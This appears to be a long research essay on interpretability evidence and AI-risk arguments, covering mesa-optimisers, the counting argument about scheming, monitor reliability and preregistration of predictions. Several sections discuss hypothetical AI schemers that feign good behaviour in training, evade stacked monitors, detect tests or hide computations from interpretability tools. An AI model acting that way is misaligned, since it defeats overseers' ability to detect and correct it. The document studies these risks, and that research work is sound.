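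The findings are still consistent with a more modest claim, that language models plan only a short way ahead before writing each token. The plans found in Claude covered one line of verse, and some open models showed little sign of planning even that far. But this isn't very reassuring, because a model can also write a plan down and follow it. Carlsmith (2023) suggests in *Scheming AIs* that developers may build agents out of language models to pursue long-term goals, and that such agents could still deceive people. People can at least read a written plan, although it may leave out some of what the model computes.

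### Internal optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the argument about internal optimisers in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is intended as the opposite of "meta") and the objective it uses in its search a mesa-objective.

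The training objective and the mesa-objective can differ even if the network performs perfectly in training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

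Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour search when a task is too varied for ready-made rules. They measured optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training supplies P bits in total and spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of search on each input. It divides the rest among N situations, each of which needs its own rule. The optimisation available in each situation is then

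(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 10 bits to build. With 2 situations, rules alone supply 500 bits per situation, while search alone supplies 100. With 100 situations, rules alone supply 10 bits per situation, while search alone still supplies 100.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that no two situations can share a rule, but each of Othello-GPT's rules covers a small part of the board and applies to many positions. If the 100 situations fell into five groups that could share rules, the rules would supply 200 bits for each group and beat search again.

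The game-playing networks support part of the argument. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela's policy network learned differently and does look ahead, but the experiments don't show that it searches a tree. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory between steps to favour mesa-optimisation. The Sokoban agent has such memory, and it extends several routes that compete with each other. Taufeeque and colleagues call that agent a mesa-optimiser, but it doesn't choose routes by their predicted value, so it fits Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition only loosely.

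The chess and Sokoban results are moderate evidence that training can produce internal planning that nobody built in. They don't show that training tends to do so, because both games reward planning unusually heavily. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

The evidence that such a network would have a goal of its own is weaker. The maze network doesn't seem to have a single clean goal, though it doesn't seem to lack goals either. But it could hardly have learned to search, so we can learn little from it about networks that do.

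Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but admitted they didn't know whether search was enough. Leela's later layers sometimes override its look-ahead, so researchers who find look-ahead in a network still can't be sure what it will do. By the same reasoning, finding a harmless objective wouldn't guarantee harmless behaviour.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related criticism of the theory in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that models in practice have not fit the implicit assumption that they are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Some readers called this a strawman, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the adolescence of technology* disagrees with them. Carlsmith takes the risk of deceptive AI seriously but shares some of Amodei's doubt. He lists confusion about goals,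 especially a fixation on idealised maximisers, among the most likely ways the AI alignment debate has gone wrong.

The maze result fits Amodei's description, but a network with several untidy goals isn't necessarily safe. The models in the emergent misalignment experiments gave harmful answers on many subjects, and researchers could observe this without showing that the models were pursuing a single goal.

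### The counting argument

Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and have goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't a schemer must value gold coins, something that almost always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. Whatever its goal, it would collect coins for now so that training wouldn't change that goal before it could act on it. Many more goals are compatible with scheming, so according to the counting argument, training will select a schemer, other things being equal.

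The strict counting argument says that training will probably produce a scheming goal because there are so many more of them. Carlsmith doesn't rely on it, because training doesn't choose at random. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step could rule out half of the remaining goals. A non-scheming goal would then need an advantage worth only 100 steps to offset the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million. The ratio is invented, but the example shows that a huge imbalance in numbers need not decide the outcome.

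Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument", which he admits is "unprincipled and informal". He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues coherent goals, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks.

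### The comparison with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a February 2024 essay published by AI Optimists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to whether neural networks overfit, a question with a known answer. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that generalises must give the right answers to new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answers. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so a counting argument implies that networks will overfit.

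One example is the addition of two numbers of up to four digits, which has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. A function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts. Trained networks do generalise to new problems, so training doesn't pick functions this way.

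Ordinary training avoids solutions that fail on new data, even though they are plentiful and close to ones that generalise. Belrose and Pope use work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to rule out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad solutions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on a second set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than guessing on new data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised. The experiments with random labels also showed that networks can memorise.

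Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. They reject its use for AI goals and apply the same objection to the hazy argument. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Alex Turner, who led the maze study, drew on a draft of their essay for a memo. He writes that the alignment field is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas" and worries that some policy proposals rest on them.

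### What to count

Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's lead author, replied that the comparison contains a "subtle but basic mathematical mistake". The comparison counts functions, but training selects among programs, meaning settings of the weights, and many programs can compute the same function.

Suppose every program has 20 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 5 bits, the other 15 can hold anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs follow the rule. If memorising the training answers takes 15 bits, only 5 bits remain to determine what the program does with new problems, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such programs. We should therefore expect generalisation if we count programs, even though most functions that fit the training answers overfit.

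This shows that counting can be a valid method, but not that the count favours schemers. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that it does, because "the goal is" takes fewer bits to write than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program leaves its goal unspecified, whatever happens to fill the gap becomes the goal. A capable schemer would behave well in training with almost any such goal. Another participant asked what counting still adds to the argument once simplicity determines the weights.

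Byrnes's argument applies only to a network that can already plan and deceive, since a network without those abilities couldn't scheme whatever its goal. He also acknowledged a disadvantage of deception: it takes extra computation, because the network has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage a schemer gets from having a simpler goal. Nobody has measured either quantity in an advanced model.

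A participant in the same discussion cited an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who had also trained the maze network. They trained an agent to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in about 2 per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin, although many strange goals would also have fitted those episodes. This is good evidence that training can produce the intended goal when the candidates are simple, but much weaker evidence about scheming, because, as Byrnes had noted, these agents were far too limited to scheme.

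Carlsmith replied to the essay that a method of reasoning can fail once and still be useful. If Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, it is reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food, even after learning that he chose golf last week in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses. The success of deep learning would count against scheming if schemers shared the property of overfitted networks that training avoids. But a schemer might pursue the same long-term goal on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is a kind of generalisation.

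*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, uses a classic puzzle to explain why the choice of what to count matters so much. In Bertrand's paradox, someone draws a random chord across a circle, and the question is how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer depends on how they draw it:

| How the chord is chosen | Chance that it is longer |
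|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a random radius as its midpoint | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as its midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method of choosing a random chord spreads probability evenly over something different. "A random chord" and "a random goal" have no definite meaning until someone specifies the method of choosing one.

A critic answered that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any set of possible goals. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced legs many times. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker when the count is further from how developers actually train AI. This position is more defensible than either the strict argument or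 the claim that counting provides no evidence.

### What interpretability adds to the counting debate

None of the seven cases includes a schemer or measures how training determines an advanced AI's goals, so they can't show whether Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent or Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 per cent is closer to the truth. The estimates also rest on different conditions, since Carlsmith assumes a capable model with coherent goals, while Belrose and Pope's figure covers future AI in general. The cases are still relevant to several of the premises that each side uses.

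The counting argument depends on the premise that networks with different internals can behave alike in training. The networks that learned modular addition did behave alike, reaching perfect accuracy with the Clock, the Pizza or some other algorithm. This only partly supports the premise, because those networks differed in method, not in anything like a goal. A modest change to the attention mechanism also determined whether networks learned the Clock or the Pizza, which nobody could have predicted by counting the algorithms that fit the data.

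Belrose and Pope suggest that scheming would be hard for neural networks because deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which can't easily carry out long chains of reasoning. The same idea had made it plausible that chess networks relied only on heuristics. Leela's ability to look ahead and Claude's reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin both weaken this idea, though deceiving developers would probably require a longer chain of reasoning than either.

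Belrose and Pope also deny that a network has a "goal slot", a separate place that training could fill with any goal. They describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might choose one in which staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. The classifier's score is an explicit inner objective, but the system wouldn't scheme to avoid lawsuits by hacking or blackmail, because the classifier never learned to reward such plans.

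The maze network gives mixed evidence about goal slots, so they remain possible but shouldn't be assumed by default. Changing one activation could redirect the mouse, much as replacing the contents of a slot would. But the edit didn't work for every destination, and it may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was rather than its goal.

### Whether networks are too tangled to check

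According to the argument from unreadable internals, developers can't know whether a network is safe because they can't inspect its reasoning. People who make the strongest form of this argument assume that nobody can identify meaningful parts of a network. Sharkey and colleagues gave a moderate version of that assumption in 2025, writing that networks don't naturally divide into components such as neurons and attention heads. The later work on neurons is fairly strong evidence against the strongest form, since about 200 neurons were enough to account for a choice between two verb forms.

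Checking a network for dangerous intentions is much harder than explaining one of its choices. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. No case comes close to allowing such predictions for a whole language model.

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability wouldn't become reliable enough to rule out deception in a superintelligent AI without a major breakthrough. He had previously thought it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. His reasons apply even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. The tools miss features and make errors, and researchers can't check their results against an independent record of what a network is computing. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy heuristics alongside their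 cleaner mechanisms.

The most serious difficulty Nanda raises is proving a negative. Finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it. It isn't clear whether ruling one out would require understanding 90 per cent of the model or 99.99 per cent. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

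Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods, such as probes that need little compute, monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. He doesn't conclude that researchers should give up on studying internals, or that they should rely on watching behaviour instead. Behavioural methods also have serious gaps, since a model may detect a test and behave well only while it lasts.

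Combining monitoring methods helps less when they miss the same dangerous actions. If two monitors each catch 80 per cent of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Catching more than 99.9 per cent, which Nanda tentatively suggests as a standard for high reliability, would take five such monitors. But a model that hid its intentions well might evade all five at once, and the share caught would then be much lower. Nanda was least confident about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and he expected these methods to help more with AI that falls short of superintelligence.

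The record therefore justifies some alarm, but less than the original argument called for. Researchers can study networks despite their complexity, but nobody can yet study one thoroughly enough to certify that it has no dangerous intentions.

### Whether a dangerous intention would be one readable feature

Some people are more optimistic because an AI can easily lie in its answers but would find it harder to fake its internal computations. If an intention to deceive corresponds to a single feature, researchers could find that feature once and then watch for it.

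Changing a single feature can change a network's behaviour. Changing one activation was often enough to redirect the maze mouse, and earlier research found one direction in language models' activations that controls whether they refuse requests. But the network may also represent the same information elsewhere. The maze team probably didn't find every way its network tracked cheese. Facts in language models are spread over many neurons, and sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusal. These results are moderate evidence against relying on one feature as an alarm.

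There might also be no separate component for deception. An AI that is good at spotting useful facts could notice that misleading its developers would help it reach a goal, and then do so with the same general abilities it uses for any other problem. No part of that computation would look deceptive when examined alone. Leela's preference for safe moves is a limited parallel, since it causes errors only in certain positions and a search for an "error feature" might find nothing.

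A narrower detector that flags conflicts between what a model represents as true and what it writes seems more feasible. It could catch deliberate lies, but not every false statement is a lie. Claude described the schoolbook method of addition after using another, and nothing suggests that it represented the method it had used and chose to conceal it. A detector of false explanations should flag that case even though a lie detector should not.

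### From past surprises to present doubt

Interpretability findings have contradicted researchers' intuitions about networks' internals, which is a good reason not to be certain of safety arguments that depend on untested claims about mechanisms. This applies to reassuring arguments as much as to alarming ones, because the surprises didn't all favor one side.

People can also discount an argument without assuming its conclusion is false. Suppose someone would put the risk of a catastrophe at 50 per cent if an alarming argument is sound and 10 per cent if it isn't. If they are 80 per cent sure it is sound, their overall estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent. If their confidence falls to 50 per cent, their estimate falls to 30 per cent. Someone who relies on a reassuring argument might put the risk at 2 per cent if it is sound and 30 per cent if it isn't. The same loss of confidence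 raises their estimate from 7.6 to 16 per cent.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the fallacy of saying that nobody can predict how AI will go and concluding that it will be fine. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* distinguishes undertakings that succeed by default from those that fail by default. Commercial flight succeeds by default because an accident usually takes several independent failures, whereas any one of several bugs can stop a new computer program from working. If a company's security engineers don't understand the system they are protecting, their uncertainty is a bad sign.

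The analogy works only if advanced AI fails by default. A commenter objected that the two sides disagree about this very premise, and that the post gives no independent reason to believe it. The objection is sound, and the post's author agreed that the argument shouldn't persuade a sceptic by itself. The author also accepts that doubt about one's own model should lower a very high estimate, for example from 99 to 90 per cent. Uncertainty about mechanisms thus neither provides evidence of safety nor establishes danger.

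Past surprises are even weaker evidence against arguments that make few claims about mechanisms. Carlsmith begins with politicians, job candidates and children asking for forgiveness, all of whom can gain by misrepresenting their motives. The argument is about incentives, so mistakes about neurons or attention heads don't affect it. It still makes some assumptions about internals, because an AI responds to such incentives only if it pursues goals and understands its situation. Behavioural evidence requires even fewer assumptions. For example, researchers could observe that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code without knowing why it did.

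Surprising mechanisms can also seem more alarming than they are, because a model that uses an unfamiliar method doesn't necessarily have unfamiliar preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for claiming, without testable evidence, that AI trained by methods like today's would have preferences very different from human ones. Sharkey and colleagues write of models' "potentially alien cognition", but one of their examples, the network that added numbers using trigonometry, still gave the answers its developers wanted.

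## Setting expectations before looking inside a network

Researchers' past expectations have often been wrong, which is a reason to be less confident in new ones and to write them down in a form that other people can check. These past failures don't show what the next network will contain.

### Room for unlisted hypotheses

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model adds two-digit numbers and can think of only two methods. The researcher assigns prior probabilities of 0.60 to memorised answers, 0.35 to the schoolbook method and 0.05 to everything else. An experiment then finds a component that roughly estimates the sum. Suppose the probability of this result (its likelihood) was 0.05 under either listed method and 0.5 under "everything else".

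Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0300 | 41% |
| Schoolbook method | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 24% |
| Unlisted | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0250 | 34% |

This researcher still thinks one of the two listed methods is probably right. If the priors had been 0.47, 0.28 and 0.25, the same result would have raised the probability of the unlisted option to 77 per cent, and the researcher would have started looking for a third method. With a prior of zero, that probability would have stayed at zero whatever the experiment found.

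The seven cases don't determine how much probability to reserve for mechanisms that nobody has proposed. Three of the 23 graded claims concerned such mechanisms, but the cases are notable partly because they were surprising. Physicists face the same problem. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) assigns a modest probability to explanations that nobody has thought of, based on experience in similar contexts, and lets optimists and pessimists choose different values. For a kind of network or behaviour that researchers have hardly studied, reserving 0.25 seems easier to defend than reserving 0.05.

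The likelihood of 0.5 is harder to justify, because "everything else" isn't a theory and doesn't imply how probable any result is. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints a 1962 exchange on this problem between the statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard. Savage said that a list of hypotheses can always be completed by adding "something else", although the probability of a result under that hypothesis will be vague. Barnard replied by asking how probable it is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true, a question nobody can answer.

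Savage also thought the method would work only if one can honestly consider "something else" rather improbable, which is difficult in interpretability. He warned that a question can hide alternatives. Asking for the melting point of californium assumes that the metal melts, when it might turn directly into a gas. Similarly, asking whether Othello-GPT linearly represents discs as black or white hid the possibility that it represents them as "mine" or "theirs".

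The answer depends heavily on the likelihood stipulated for the unlisted option. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the unlisted option would end at 10 per cent if its prior were 0.05, and at 40 per cent if its prior were 0.25. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, avoid this by leaving both the prior and the likelihood of the unlisted option unspecified. Nobody can then calculate how probable any hypothesis is overall, only the ratios between the listed hypotheses. In the addition example, the ratio of memorised answers to the schoolbook method is 12 to 7 both before and after the experiment.

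Their own example shows why ratios aren't enough. A food inspector assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 per cent in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. If she started with equal priors, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But five positives had a probability of only 0.00032 even in a careless kitchen, so she considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the probability that the strips are contaminated is 99.97 per cent. A low likelihood under every listed hypothesis is therefore a reason to look for others, even for someone who won't assign a probability to "everything else".

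A researcher who wants to assign a likelihood under "everything else" should choose it before the experiment. The probabilities of all possible results under "everything else" have to add up to 1, so giving 0.5 to one result leaves only 0.5 for the rest. Someone who picks the likelihood after seeing the result can always make it high enough to favor "everything else".

### Scoring a recorded prediction

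Recorded predictions are more useful with a rule for scoring them. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast scores −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. The same formula gives a language model's loss on a token.

In answer to TurnTrout's maze questionnaire, one commenter gave a 15 per cent probability, and another 35 per cent, that editing at most 0.01 per cent of the network's activations could send the mouse to a range of places.

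| Forecast | Cost if true | Cost if false |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| 35% | 1.05 | 0.43 |

Under this rule, confident answers that turn out to be wrong receive large penalties. A third commenter answered 1 per cent, which would receive a penalty of 4.61 if the statement is true. Forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. For someone who believes the probability is 35 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.65 if they report that figure and 0.77 if they report 15 per cent.

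Which forecast was better depends on whether the statement is true, but the commenters answered different wordings of the question, and Mini and colleagues didn't report the share of mazes in which the mouse reached its target. The first commenter also pointed out that the answer depends on what counts as an activation. The successful edit changed one of the 32,768 numbers in a layer, which is within the limit. If each of the layer's 128 channels counted as one activation, the same edit would have changed 0.8 per cent of them and exceeded the limit. Anyone scoring the forecasts therefore has to choose a reading first, and can choose the one that favours their preferred forecaster.

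Another commenter made a more precise prediction, with 75 per cent confidence. The commenter expected that, in very large mazes, the team would find no edit to under 10 per cent of activations that brought the mouse to cheese in the top left or bottom right at least 33 per cent of the time, within a stated number of steps. Even this prediction was hard to score, because Turner's rough estimates were above the 33 per cent threshold for the top left and below it for the bottom right. It may have failed for one corner and held for the other.

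A question that strangers could score might ask whether changing at most three of the 32,768 activations brings the mouse to a randomly chosen square, by a path no more than twice as long as the direct route, in at least 75 of 100 random mazes of a fixed size. Such a question takes longer to write but leaves little room for argument.

### Presence, use and generality

"Does the model plan its rhymes?" combines several questions with different answers. In the open models, probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families tested, but patching at that position had a large effect in only one. A forecaster can ask separately whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, and whether the same holds in other models or on other inputs.

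Splitting the question also exposes overconfidence. Suppose a researcher is 80 per cent sure that the information is present, 60 per cent sure that the model uses it if it is present, and 50 per cent sure that the result holds in other models if this one uses it. The probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24 per cent. A researcher who felt 80 per cent sure that "language models plan their rhymes" may have been thinking only of the first part.

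Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found that locating a decision inside a network does not guarantee being able to change it. They studied mistakes in which a language model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, in the middle of an otherwise correct calculation. Across five open models and two kinds of problem, between 70 and 100 per cent of these wrong signs had their strongest internal support in the last quarter of the network. The researchers then subtracted a "sign" direction from the activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, this corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in one kind of calculus problem held out for testing. In Phi-4, where they could locate the decision equally well, it corrected almost none.

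Phi-4 seems to write the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. It also typically gave its chosen sign over 50 million times the probability of the other. The best Llama figure is based on only 14 errors, but the difference between the models is large. Someone who had seen the location results and the successful edit in Llama could easily have predicted that the edit would work in Phi-4 too.

One reader of the maze questionnaire suggested writing predictions in the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this; if it doesn't, I expect that". The reader argued that people can otherwise explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. Separate predictions about presence, use and generality suit this form because each depends on the answer to the one before.

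### Null models and rival mechanisms

A result is evidence for a mechanism only if the result would be less likely without that mechanism. If a probe has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding whether or not the network learned anything, its success is not evidence that the network learned something. Before an experiment, a researcher can therefore choose a null model that lacks the mechanism and predict its score.

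*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models besides a network with random weights. Researchers can randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network. Several of these take no more computation than a single run of the network, and 20 randomised copies are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05.

The null model has to match the real finding in other respects, such as circuit size. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used thousands of combinations of published methods and settings to search GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers mattered most. The statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs of real circuits and 67.7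 per cent of pairs of random circuits from the same range of sizes, so the real circuits looked less stable. But large random circuits lowered the random figure, because they touch every component and always produce the same statement. Between circuits of equal size, the statements differed less often for real circuits (27.5 per cent) than for random ones (42.3 per cent).

The same study gives a reason to record the method along with the prediction. The two most common statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers (41.1 per cent of the combinations of settings that produced a statement) and mainly to late layers (28.5 per cent). A researcher who predicted "early layers" without naming the settings could probably have found some that supported the prediction. Mahale tested one small model on one task, so the problem may be smaller or larger for other models and tasks.

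Beating a null model shows that the network learned something, but not that it learned the proposed mechanism. Showing that requires a rival mechanism that predicts a different result. Turner's team had such a rival before the maze project began, when it planned to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered as well as walking distance. If a result is 80 per cent likely under one mechanism and 20 per cent likely under its rival, it shifts the odds between them by a factor of four. If it is 80 per cent likely under both, the experiment can't separate them, which is better to know before running it.

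### Preregistration in interpretability

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the data. Its purpose, according to *The Preregistration Revolution* (2017), is to separate prediction from postdiction, which means forming an explanation from existing observations. AI venues do not require preregistration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* requires a blind prediction on new models, followed by intervention and then validation. Researchers must register the prediction before they generate the test data. Sharkey and colleagues ask whether researchers could judge explanations by how well they predict unusual failures. *Position* proposes that papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.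 None of the ten papers in its main audit had a section devoted to such assumptions.

A few interpretability researchers already preregister their work, usually by storing a dated plan in version control software:

- Agarwal and colleagues fixed 29 checks before looking at their test data. Their models passed 23, and they reported the six failures.
- Mahale wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each direction the result could take, so that neither could be presented as a surprise.
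- *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never moves an unscoreable one into another category. Two of the seven results that its plan had named as refuting a claim occurred.
- *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, reports the reverse of what it set out to support. Because the analysis was already fixed, readers have less reason to suspect that someone steered it towards a striking result.

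Failed predictions can also be productive. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) attributes three of its most useful results to numerical thresholds set in advance, since researchers can't quietly weaken a claim that misses its threshold.

Agarwal and colleagues chose their layers and thresholds using a first batch of 1,000 cases, so the 23 passes mainly show that patterns they had already seen held up in new data. The passes don't measure how good researchers' prior models are, because to test a prior model, a researcher has to record the prediction before examining the first batch.

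A dated file also can't prove that nobody ran the experiment beforehand, which is a particular problem when experiments are easy to run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Researchers could still lie, but they would be more likely to get caught. *Reproducibility* cites evidence that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

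### Predictions in exploratory work

The most serious objection to setting expectations in advance is that much of interpretability research is exploratory. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for, so they can't specify a hypothesis or an analysis, and a rigid plan might make them miss something unexpected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this objection and exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses.

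According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, preregistration doesn't forbid exploration and only requires researchers to label it. Researchers can also write down what they expect without committing to an analysis. The maze team did this throughout an exploratory project, and one line would have been enough to record what Turner expected before he changed the activation in channel 55. Mini and colleagues explain that he skipped this step "in a fit of passion", which suggests that recording a prediction has to be very quick if researchers are to do it even when they are excited.

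Before anyone had imagined high-low frequency detectors, a researcher could not have predicted them specifically, but could have recorded a probability that the early layers of InceptionV1 contained some common kind of neuron that nobody had described. Over many projects, such forecasts would provide the evidence now missing for choosing between a prior of 5 per cent and one of 25 per cent. A researcher who gives unlisted explanations a 5 per cent probability in each of 40 investigations should expect one to be right in about two. If that happens in ten, 25 per cent would have been the better prior.
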